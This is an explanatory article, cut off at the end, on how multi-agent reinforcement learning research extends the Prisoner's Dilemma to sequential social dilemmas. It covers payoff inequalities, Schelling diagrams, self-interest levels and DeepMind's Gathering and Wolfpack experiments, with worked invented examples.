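# Prisoner's Dilemmas with complex states and actions in multi-agent machine learning

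## What does the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma leave out?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known example. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later gave it its name and the story of two prisoners in separate cells who can each stay silent or testify against the other. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have since used this game and its relatives to study cooperation. In these games, the players only choose between two moves, "cooperate" and "defect".

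Since 2017, researchers in multi-agent machine learning, the study of several programs that learn in a shared environment, have built a different kind of dilemma. Their agents move around small simulated worlds where they harvest, clean, hunt and attack, and none of their actions is labelled "cooperate". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) named these games sequential social dilemmas. They keep the incentives of the older games but change nearly everything else.

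### Two moves, four payoffs

In one standard version of the Prisoner's Dilemma the players earn these points, with the row player's points first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players cooperate, each gets the reward R, which is 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment P, which is 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T, which is 4, and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff S, which is 0.

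If the other player cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the better reply in both cases, and since the game is symmetric, the same holds for the other player. Two players who reason correctly therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player gains by changing only their own move.

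The payoffs in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2024) can be read as a choice between defecting, which earns a player 1 point, and cooperating, which gives the other player 3 points. Each defection therefore leaves the pair with 2 fewer points in total than cooperation would.

The exact numbers matter less than their order. Leibo and colleagues count a two-move game as a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four inequalities:

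1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. (With the payoffs above, taking turns averages 2 points a round, against 3.)
4. T > R or P > S. At least one motive to defect exists.

The fourth inequality contains two motives, greed and fear. Greed means that T exceeds R, so a player would rather exploit a cooperator than cooperate too. Fear means that P exceeds S, so a player would rather defect against a defector than be exploited. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, uses these terms only for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, not for emotions. These differences distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma from two other classic games, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

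| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove or Snowdrift, has greed without fear. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, as when two drivers both refuse to swerve, so the best reply is always the opposite of what the other does. The third inequality matters here because it excludes games in which one cooperator and one defector together earn more than two cooperators do. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* covers versions of Chicken with this payoff structure, where universal cooperation is no longer the goal.

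In Stag Hunt, players have a reason to defect out of fear but not out of greed. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the other will settle for a hare. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* points out that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of the single-round game. A credible promise to cooperate is enough to solve a Stag Hunt, since a player who expects cooperation wants to cooperate. It doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

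Because of this difference, Willis and colleagues call the Prisoner's Dilemma a strict social dilemma and the other two games partial ones. They also dispute the list of inequalities, because they think some of them are justified only if the players hold particular beliefs. Their definition instead requires that each act of cooperation raise the group's total. The two definitions agree on the three games in the table.

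### What repetition adds

A player's move can affect what the other player does later only if the game is repeated. The standard example is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport used it to win a computer tournament organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Whether a player does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat depends on how much that player cares about later rounds. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the present value of a point earned in the next round. Steady cooperation earns 3 points in every round, for a total value of 3/(1 − γ). Permanent defection earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total value of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is worth more whenever γ exceeds 1/3. Defecting in every other round is also worth less than steady cooperation whenever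 γ exceeds 1/3.

The argument holds only if the game is open-ended. If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it, because their moves can't affect any later round. Since the last round is already settled, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even in an open-ended game, permanent defection is still an equilibrium alongside the cooperative ones, which *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes as "notoriously hard to converge to" for agents that simply maximise their own reward. Tit-for-tat also assumes that a player can tell what the other's last move was, and that the move was clearly either cooperation or defection.

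### Five missing features

Those assumptions often fail outside the matrix. Willis and colleagues describe villagers who share a forest. Each profits from every tree felled, but the forest degrades if they fell too many. Leibo and colleagues list five features of real dilemmas that a two-by-two matrix leaves out, and a version of this forest with just two villagers has all five.

Real dilemmas extend over time. A villager overharvests by felling many trees over a season, and the harm, a thinner forest, appears years later. The payoff matrix omits this by treating the choice as instantaneous and the payoff as immediate.

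It is also hard to tell which act is a defection. A villager who fells an oak may be taking part of a sustainable quota or starting to clear the hillside, and the act looks the same either way. The two cases differ in the rule the villager is following, which might be "one tree a week, and never a sapling". A rule that determines what an agent does next from what it observes is called a policy. Leibo and colleagues apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies, not single actions.

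The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has only two actions, cooperate and defect, but policies can be cooperative to different degrees. Someone who takes two trees more than a fair share from a shared forest is less cooperative than someone who takes none extra, but much more cooperative than someone who brings in a logging crew. A researcher who wants to classify such behaviour as cooperation or defection has to decide where each category ends, and some behaviour will fit neither.

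The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma also leaves out timing, because both players of a matrix game commit before either learns what the other has chosen. In the forest, a villager who hears the other's saw in the first week can change plans in the second, when the season has barely begun. Such decisions are only roughly simultaneous, since early signs of one player's choice can influence the other's.

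Finally, neither villager sees the whole forest. A greedy neighbour or a storm might have caused a bare patch on the far slope, and a neighbour can take trees without being seen. A villager who mistook storm damage for theft and retaliated would start a needless feud, while one who missed a real theft would let the neighbour gain from it.

In principle, a game with complex states and actions can still be written as a payoff matrix, with a row and column for every possible policy, but the matrix omits how an agent comes to play a given row. An agent that learns by trial and error has to learn whether to cooperate while it is still learning how, and cooperating may be much harder or easier to learn than defecting. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a narrow corridor, where cooperating can mean standing aside for a partner and defecting can mean blocking a rival, so either may require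 coordination. They concede that realism alone would not justify a more complex model, and write that the matrix would be the better model if extended games led to the same conclusions.

### Markov games and agents that learn

Researchers usually model these richer situations as Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states, each a complete description of the world at one moment, including where every tree and villager stands. At every time step, each agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the state, and picks an action. The current state and the agents' joint actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A matrix game is the special case with a single state that every agent can see.

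An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the same discount factor as before, now applied to time steps. With γ = 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. An agent with a much lower γ would give it almost no weight, which matters in any game where the benefits of restraint arrive late.

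Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

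The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 3, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1. The new target is 1 + 2.97 = 3.97, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to about 2.2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it acts at random, because otherwise it would never learn how good the alternatives are. A large world has too many states to list in a table, so a neural network computes the estimates instead. Policy gradient methods, the other main family, adjust the policy directly towards actions that have led to higher returns.

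With finitely many states and actions and a suitable learning rate, a single Q-learner in a fixed environment provably converges to the correct values. When a second agent is also learning, the environment is no longer fixed. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that each agent experiences any improvement in another agent's policy as a change in its environment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if an agent's partner cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.7 points a round and defecting 3.7. If the partner learns to cooperate only 10% of the time, these values fall to 0.3 and 1.3, so the values the agent learned are out of date even though the rules of the game haven't changed.

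An independent learner maximises its own reward and treats the other learning agents as part of its environment, so it ignores the cause of this drift. Leibo and colleagues chose such learners deliberately, and describe the choice as a form of bounded rationality because the agents never reason about one another's learning. The agents cope with the drift only by discarding old experience and training on recent data. This is a weakness for an engineer who wants good performance, but Leibo and colleagues wanted to find out what social behaviour emerges from a particular learning rule, so the changing environment was part of what they were studying.

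When the game is repeated, independent learners with a little memory can learn to cooperate, even though defecting in the example just given scores exactly 1 point more whatever the partner does. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs of Q-learners that remember the previous round and never stop exploring. Because these learners keep drifting between strategies, the study measured the share of time each pair spends in each strategy. The main cooperative strategy was win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Meylahn and Schäfer derived a threshold for the discount factor above which this strategy should be more stable than constant defection, and tested it in simulations of 200 million rounds across 13,680 settings. The threshold scored between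 0.85 and 0.95 at predicting whether cooperation or defection would dominate, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the same outcome scores at most 0.5.

For the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, their formula puts the threshold above 1 if the agents explore at all. No discount factor is that high, so the formula predicts defection however patient the learners are. If R rises to 3.6 and P falls to 0.4, with random moves in 10% of rounds, the threshold drops to about 0.31. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same two learners should now cooperate most of the time.

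## How can one tell that a complex game still contains a Prisoner's Dilemma?

In a game where agents walk around and pick apples, researchers have to measure the payoffs R, S, T and P because there is no payoff matrix to read them from. They train cooperative and defecting policies, play them against each other, and check whether the average returns satisfy the four social dilemma inequalities. Leibo and colleagues based their definition of a sequential social dilemma on this procedure.

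### The definition

The definition has three ingredients: a Markov game, a set of policies that count as cooperation, and a set of policies that count as defection. The two sets must be disjoint, meaning that no policy belongs to both. Pick a cooperative policy C, a defecting policy D and a starting state s. Let V(X, Y) be the expected discounted return, from s onwards, of a player who follows policy X while the other player follows Y. Then:

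- R = V(C, C)
- S = V(C, D)
- T = V(D, C)
- P = V(D, D)

These four numbers make up the empirical payoff matrix. The game is a sequential social dilemma if they satisfy the inequalities for at least one starting state. This is a weak requirement, because the other starting states need not present a dilemma. For example, two villagers may face a dilemma if they start with a healthy forest, but not if they start with a bare hillside, where there is nothing to overharvest.

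To sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, a researcher needs a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two cut-offs. Policies that attack less often than the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those that attack more often than the upper one count as defecting, and the rest belong to neither set. The conclusion therefore applies to the game together with these two sets, and a researcher who draws them differently may reach a different conclusion about the same game.

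### The test, step by step

Leibo and colleagues ran the test on Gathering, a game in which two players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a delay. Each player also has a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a fixed time. Firing earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The test has five steps:

1. Train policies under different conditions. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit.
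2. Label the policies. Agents fired less where apples were plentiful and removals were short, so policies from those versions became the cooperators. Policies from versions with scarce apples and long removals became the defectors.
3. Play every pairing. Draw a cooperator and a defector for each player, and play the combinations for an episode of 1,000 steps each.
4. Average the returns. Keep drawing and playing until the averages settle.
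5. Check the inequalities, separately for each version of the game.

Most versions of Gathering that passed were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed exists because a player who removes a peaceful rival can take all the apples. Fear exists because two aggressive players keep removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player who faces an aggressive one gets none. P is therefore higher than S.

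In Wolfpack, the other game in the study, two wolves hunt prey and earn more if both are close by when one catches it. Depending on the size of this bonus and on how close the second wolf had to be, the test yielded payoff matrices for Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Some matrices were not social dilemmas at all, either because mutual cooperation earned no more than mutual defection or because neither greed nor fear gave a reason to defect.

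### An invented example

Suppose two agents play an apple game and their average returns per episode come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 30, 30 | 8, 41 |
| **Defect** | 41, 8 | 15, 15 |

R is 30, which exceeds both P (15) and S (8). Twice R is 60, which exceeds T + S = 49. Greed (T − R) is 41 − 30 = 11 and fear (P − S) is 15 − 8 = 7. Both are positive, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

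Suppose the designer enlarges the map so that a peaceful agent can escape an aggressive one, and S rises from 8 to 18 while the other averages stay the same. Greed is still 11, but fear is now 15 − 18 = −3, so the game is of the Chicken type. The third inequality, which requires mutual cooperation to score higher than taking turns exploiting each other, still holds by 60 to 59, but it would fail if S rose to 20.

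Sampling error matters when the margins are this small. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, ten episodes per cell give the fear estimate of 7 a standard error of about 9, which is too large to tell whether fear exists. A hundred episodes per cell reduce it to about 3. More episodes with the same policies can't correct for an unlucky training run, though, so researchers also need several policies of each kind.

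### More than two players

With five players and two kinds of policy, a full payoff table has 32 cells. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, and two curves can replace the table. C(x) is the average return of a cooperator when x of the other players cooperate, and D(x) is the average return of a defector in the same situation. The plot of these curves is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about choices between two options in a 1973 paper on hockey helmets, concealed weapons and daylight saving.

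Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, apply conditions that, for N players, amount to these:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0). Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0). Everyone cooperating beats being the only cooperator.
3. D(x) > C(x) when x is large (greed), or when x is small (fear), or both.

With two players, C(1) is R, C(0) is S, D(1) is T and D(0) is P, so these are the earlier inequalities without the one about taking turns. A game can therefore qualify even if the group earns most when a few members defect.

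A simple public goods game shows how to read the diagram. Five players each have $1, which they can keep or put into a common fund. The fund triples, and all five share it equally.

| Other cooperators (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator's return, C(x)** | $0.60 | $1.20 | $1.80 | $2.40 | $3.00 |
| **Defector's return, D(x)** | $1.00 | $1.60 | $2.20 | $2.80 | $3.40 |

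When an agent switches from cooperation to defection, the others' actions stay the same, so the returns to compare are the two in the same column. Defection pays 40 cents more in every column, so the game has both greed and fear. Yet five cooperators get $3 each, while five defectors get only $1 each. If the defector's curve were higher only on the right, the game would have greed without fear, like Chicken, and if it were higher only on the left, the game would resemble Stag Hunt.

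### A cleaning game without fear

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues reported Schelling diagrams for two games of this kind. In OpenHarvest, apples grow back faster when more apples hang nearby, so an agent that strips a patch harms everyone. In OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. The games extend Commons Harvest and Clean Up with hidden rules that the agents have to discover.

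All five players were copies of GPT-6-Luna, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers told each cooperator to care about the whole group and each defector to care only about its own score. For each number of cooperators from zero to five, they ran three episodes of five trials, with up to 400 steps per trial.

In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators for every value of x, so the game has both greed and fear. OpenCleanup has greed but not fear. It has greed because a defector among four cooperators earned more than each agent did when all five cooperated. It lacks fear because a lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than a defector did when all five defected, since even the agent that cleans the river gets no apples unless the river is clean.

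Whether a game is a strict or only a partial dilemma affects what an experiment can prove. In a strict dilemma, defection always gives a higher payoff, so an agent that cooperates gives up some of its own reward. OpenCleanup and some versions of Wolfpack are only partial dilemmas in the sense of Willis and colleagues, though games of this family are often presented as extended Prisoner's Dilemmas. In OpenCleanup, an agent may clean the river out of self-interest.

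The OpenCleanup result rests on three episodes for each mix of players. The labels reflect the agents' instructions, not their measured behaviour. Defectors were free to clean, so D(0) is the return when all five agents look after themselves, which may differ from the return when nobody cleans. The result may not carry over to the original Clean Up. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, tested that game with seven agents and found that at least two had to clean at the same time to reduce the pollution, so a lone cleaner might gain little.

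### Players with unequal payoffs

So far every player has faced the same payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), a study of fairness rewards for unequal agents, states the inequalities separately for each agent. The first three must hold for every agent, and either all agents must have greed or all must have fear. The dilemma is asymmetric if at least one of the four payoffs differs between two agents.

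Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, with a minus sign:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each prisoner's own payoffs satisfy all the conditions, so both face the same dilemma. The second prisoner's best outcome, five years, is worse than the first prisoner's worst outcome, three years, but this doesn't matter because the conditions never compare one agent's payoffs with another's. Rescaling each prisoner's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 makes the two sets identical.

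The conditions require a shared motive, so read literally, they exclude a game in which one agent has only greed and the other has only fear, even though both have a reason to defect.

Demir and colleagues used Schelling diagrams with separate curves for each type of agent to check four unequal games. They made cooperators by blocking certain actions. In their version of Harvest, for example, a cooperator couldn't fire at others or pick apples where few were left. Both types of agent got more reward by defecting in all four games.

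One of those games, Coins, shows a limit of stating the conditions agent by agent. A red agent and a blue agent can pick up coins of either colour, but each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. In the unequal version, one agent earns 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5. If the high earner takes the low earner's coin, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1, so the total rises by 0.5. The total would rise by the same amount if the low earner collected that coin. The high earner therefore gives up 1.5 points by leaving the coin for the low earner to collect, without increasing the group's total. The 2024 definition by Willis and colleagues requires each act of cooperation to raise that total, so this restraint wouldn't count as cooperation. When payoffs are unequal, a researcher has to decide whether a point is worth the same whichever agent gets it.

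### How the test can mislead

Whether a game counts as a Prisoner's Dilemma depends heavily on which policies are used to build the payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues trained cooperators and defectors in opposite versions of Gathering, then played them against each other in every version they tested. An agent that has learned to fight over scarce apples may keep fighting where apples are plentiful, even though agents trained there would leave each other alone. The matrix for the plentiful version then includes a defector that training in that version wouldn't have produced.

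The result also depends on the cut-offs. In the invented example, suppose a researcher raises the lower cut-off so that agents that shoot only when attacked also count as cooperators. These agents are harder to exploit. If including them raised S from 8 to 18 and the other averages did not change, the same game would be classified as Chicken instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The sampled policies also may not be best replies, meaning policies that earn as much as possible given what the others do. The matrix compares only two kinds of policy, while the game allows many more. In the invented example, two defectors earn 15 points each. If a third policy, such as harvesting a remote corner of the map, earned 20 points against a defector, either player would gain by switching to it, so mutual defection would be an equilibrium of the matrix but not of the game.

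Willis and colleagues found a case where learners missed a better policy. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. This looks like a social dilemma, and agents trained from scratch behaved as if it were one. They ate almost only red mushrooms and earned low returns.

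However, eating a mushroom also makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms gains again when others eat the new ones that grow, so Willis and colleagues concluded that even a purely selfish agent should prefer green. The learning agents did not discover this because the benefit arrives many steps later. Agents that began alone and gained companions one at a time did learn to prefer green, since a green mushroom is worth 2 points to a lone agent.

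The Schelling diagram supported this explanation. Agents generally earned more with the cooperative policies, and the group's total was highest with one defector, so the game failed the test. Poor results among self-interested learners therefore do not establish a social dilemma, because the agents may have failed to learn. The opposite mistake can occur if agents never learn to exploit a cooperator in any training run. The estimate of T will then be too low, and the game will not look like a social dilemma.

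### How severe is the dilemma?

The inequalities establish whether a dilemma exists, but they don't measure how hard it is to resolve. In their 2024 paper, Willis and colleagues proposed measuring this with the self-interest level. Suppose every player keeps a fraction s of its own rewards and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the others do. A high level means that a little sharing is enough to resolve the dilemma.

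In the invented Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 11 points, and the other agent loses 22. With sharing, the defector keeps a fraction s of its gain but also bears a fraction 1 − s of the other's loss. Defecting on a cooperator is then worse than cooperating when 11s < 22(1 − s), that is, when s is below 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is better whenever s is below 26/33, which is a looser condition, so the self-interest level is 2/3. For the standard payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, it is 3/4.

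When S rises to 18, an agent that defects on a cooperator still gains 11 points, but the other agent loses only 12. The self-interest level drops to 12/23, or about 0.52, so the agents have to share more than before, even though fear has disappeared. Yet if one agent cooperates and the other defects, which is now an equilibrium, they earn 59 of a possible 60 points between them, while two defectors in the original version earn only 30. The self-interest level measures how much sharing it takes to make everyone cooperate, which can be a lot even when the group would lose little without sharing.

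This algebra isn't practical for a game with rivers and orchards, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents. They first trained the agents without any sharing, which tends to produce selfish policies, and then lowered s in steps while training continued. Their estimate was the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total they had measured. They started from selfish policies because, if agents abandon such policies once they share enough, a selfish equilibrium probably no longer exists.

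For Commons Harvest with seven agents, the average total was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33. For Clean Up, it was between 0.25 and 0.29. An agent that keeps 29% in a group of seven values its own apple 2.5 times as much as another agent's. Both levels are far below the 0.75 of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, partly because there are more players. The lowest possible level is 1/n, which is 0.5 for two players and 0.14 for seven.

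These estimates also depend on how the agents learn. In a separate test, Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only ever played alone. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own rewards than the estimated level, though they took longer. The standard for full cooperation is also only the best result the trained agents achieved. In Commons Harvest, seven agents that shared all rewards equally still collected fewer apples than one agent playing alone, so they would have collected more if six of them had stayed in an empty corner and left the harvest to the seventh.

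## What do two self-interested learners do in an extended game?

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind began this line of research with two games, Gathering and Wolfpack. In each game, two agents learned at the same time, each from its own reward alone. Much as their incentives would suggest, the agents fought in Gathering when apples were scarce and hunted together in Wolfpack when joint hunting brought a large reward. More surprisingly, agents with larger neural networks cooperated less in Gathering and more in Wolfpack, although both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

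### The set-up

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid, in episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step an agent picks one of eight actions: move forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, fire a beam, or stand still. It sees only the squares up to 15 ahead and 10 to either side, as colours, with itself in blue and its opponent in red. It isn't told that apples are valuable or beams are hostile, so it has to learn both from its rewards.

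Each agent has its own deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each of the eight actions from this window. The default network has two hidden layers of 32 units. The input is 1,008 numbers (16 by 21 squares, with three colour values each), so a fully connected network of this shape has about 34,000 weights. All actions are random at the start of training, and the random share then falls steadily to 10%. Each agent stores its latest 100,000 steps of experience and trains on random samples from them.

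These networks have no memory, so an agent chooses its action from the current window alone. It can't retaliate for an attack that happened 50 steps ago, which largely rules out tit-for-tat.

### Gathering

In Gathering, the two agents compete for apples. Each can fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent that hits its rival twice "tags" it and removes it from the game for a while.

The researchers measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both agents were in play. Without this division, an agent that kept its rival out of play would get a low score, because it would have no target for most of the episode.

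After 40 million training steps, or 40,000 episodes, agents fired most where apples returned slowly and tagged players stayed out for a long time. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

Leibo and colleagues call the length of a removal the "conflict cost". Despite the name, longer removals may not deter fighting, because the agent that gets hit loses the time while the shooter gains more time alone with the apples. Where apples return faster than one agent can pick them, that extra time doesn't help the shooter, and the agents leave each other alone.

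Fighting wastes time, but an agent that faces an aggressive rival still does better by fighting back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch yields 200 apples over a 1,000-step episode as long as someone is there to pick them. Two peaceful agents get 100 each. If only one agent shoots, the other might spend 800 steps off the map. The shooter picks 160 apples in that time and half of the other 40, but misses about 10 while aiming, so it ends with 170 and its victim with 20. If both shoot, each might pick 60 apples during 300 steps alone and another 20 between shots while both are present. Each then has 80 apples, which is fewer than the 100 they would get by staying peaceful but four times what an agent gets if it doesn't shoot back.

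In *SEA* (2023), independent learners showed similar behaviour in a much larger food-gathering game with 495 agents and 1,847 pieces of food. They either killed other agents to monopolise the food or became passive.

Researchers now use the name "Gathering" for more than one game. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses it for a game in which apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, as in Commons Harvest. Two studies of programs written by language models, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), keep the original game's fixed timer for regrowth.

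### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, a wolf that catches the prey alone gets a lone reward. If the other wolf is within a certain distance, called the capture radius, each gets a larger team reward. The team reward is larger because two wolves are supposed to protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

The researchers measured cooperation as the average number of wolves per capture, which lies between 1 and 2. It rose when they increased the team reward relative to the lone reward or widened the capture radius. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Some pairs met before hunting together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived.

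Wolfpack can have the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues don't explain why, but the rules suggest a reason. A nearby partner never reduces a wolf's reward for a capture, so hunting alone can bring more reward only because it saves the time spent waiting for the partner.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can lead to all three games. A lone capture is worth 1 point. Two cooperative wolves make 40 joint captures per episode. A lone hunter doesn't wait, so it makes 50 captures when paired with a cooperative wolf. The cooperative wolf makes none but is sometimes close enough to share the reward. Two lone hunters stay apart and make 25 captures each.

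| Team reward | Captures with the cooperative partner close | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20% | 48 | 12 | 52 | 25 | 4 | 13 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | 20% | 80 | 20 | 60 | 25 | −20 | 5 | Stag Hunt |
| 2 | 70% | 80 | 70 | 85 | 25 | 5 | −45 | Chicken |

When the team reward is small, a wolf gains more from the speed of hunting alone than it loses by giving up the bonus. A larger team reward removes greed, but fear remains because a cooperative wolf still does badly with a partner who won't wait. A radius wide enough for the cooperative wolf to share most of the captures removes fear but brings greed back, because the lone hunter then usually collects the team reward without waiting.

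Other researchers have since used Wolfpack to test teamwork with unfamiliar partners. In *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), each hunter next to the captured prey earns 2 points for every hunter there, so three hunters earn 6 points each.

### Three changes to the agents

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents' discount factor, the amount of experience they stored and the size of their networks.

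Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to later rewards, defected more in both games. This is the opposite of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where patience helps cooperation because a patient player cares about future retaliation. In Gathering, patience encourages aggression because an agent has to spend time aiming before it can have the apples to itself. With a discount factor of 0.99, an apple collected 50 steps after a shot keeps 61% of its value. At 0.9 it keeps about 0.5%, so an impatient agent has almost no reason to shoot. The researchers offer this explanation only for Gathering and don't say why patient wolves hunted alone more often.

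By contrast, agents defected less in both games when the researchers raised the amount of stored experience from 100,000 steps to a million. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience with a rival helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim, and that wolves get more chances to learn to coordinate. But a larger store also keeps older experience, from when the other agent behaved differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, warn that such outdated experience can confuse independent learners. The comparison can't show whether agents defected less because they had more data or because some of it was old.

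Network size was the only change that had opposite effects in the two games. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's summary of the work (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), reports that agents with the larger network were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, agents with the larger network made fewer lone captures.

### Why size might work in both directions

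Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each behaviour is to carry out. To tag a rival in Gathering, an agent has to line up with a moving target, turn towards it and hit it twice, so the right action depends on where the rival is and where it is going. A peaceful agent can mostly ignore the rival and walk to the nearest apple, though two very efficient collectors would also avoid heading for the same apple.

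In Wolfpack, cooperating is harder than defecting. A lone wolf only has to follow the prey, while a wolf hunting in a pack also has to take account of its partner and sometimes hold back when the prey is within reach. On this account, a larger network makes an agent better at whichever behaviour requires more coordination, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

A payoff matrix can't show this effect, because it leaves out how much practice an agent needs before it can hunt in a pack or hit a moving rival. If Gathering and Wolfpack both produce the matrix of a Prisoner's Dilemma, an analysis of the matrices predicts the same behaviour in both. Adjusting the payoffs to reflect the difficulty wouldn't help either, since an agent can't learn to pursue a high payoff it has never experienced.

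*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* links joint hunting to representations inside the agents' networks that depend on distance. A peer reviewer objected that the study had shown only correlations. To show that these representations cause joint hunting, the researchers would have to alter them and see whether the hunting changes.

### Is firing the same as defecting?

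The beam count is only a proxy for defection. It includes misses, and it doesn't distinguish an agent that fires in self-defence from one that started the fight. It also depends on both skill and willingness to attack. An accurate agent needs fewer shots to remove its rival, which lowers the count, but it also shortens the time both are in play. The researchers divide the count by that time, so better aim could raise or lower the final measure. This makes the result on network size harder to interpret, because larger networks may well aim better.

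In other games, the beam can help preserve the apples. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes how agents in Harvest learn to shut some players out so that the rest can keep harvesting. Apples in Gathering don't need preserving, because they return on a timer however many are left.

Wang and colleagues provide better support for the proxy, because they labelled policies in Gathering without counting shots. They trained defectors to maximise only their own reward and cooperators to give the other agent's reward half as much weight as their own, and blended the two to produce policies in between. As in a Prisoner's Dilemma, total reward rose when both agents became more cooperative, but either could gain by becoming less cooperative while the other stayed the same. They also trained a separate network to recognise defectors from their movements, and its main clue was how often an agent fired.

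### Is it size, difficulty or incentive?

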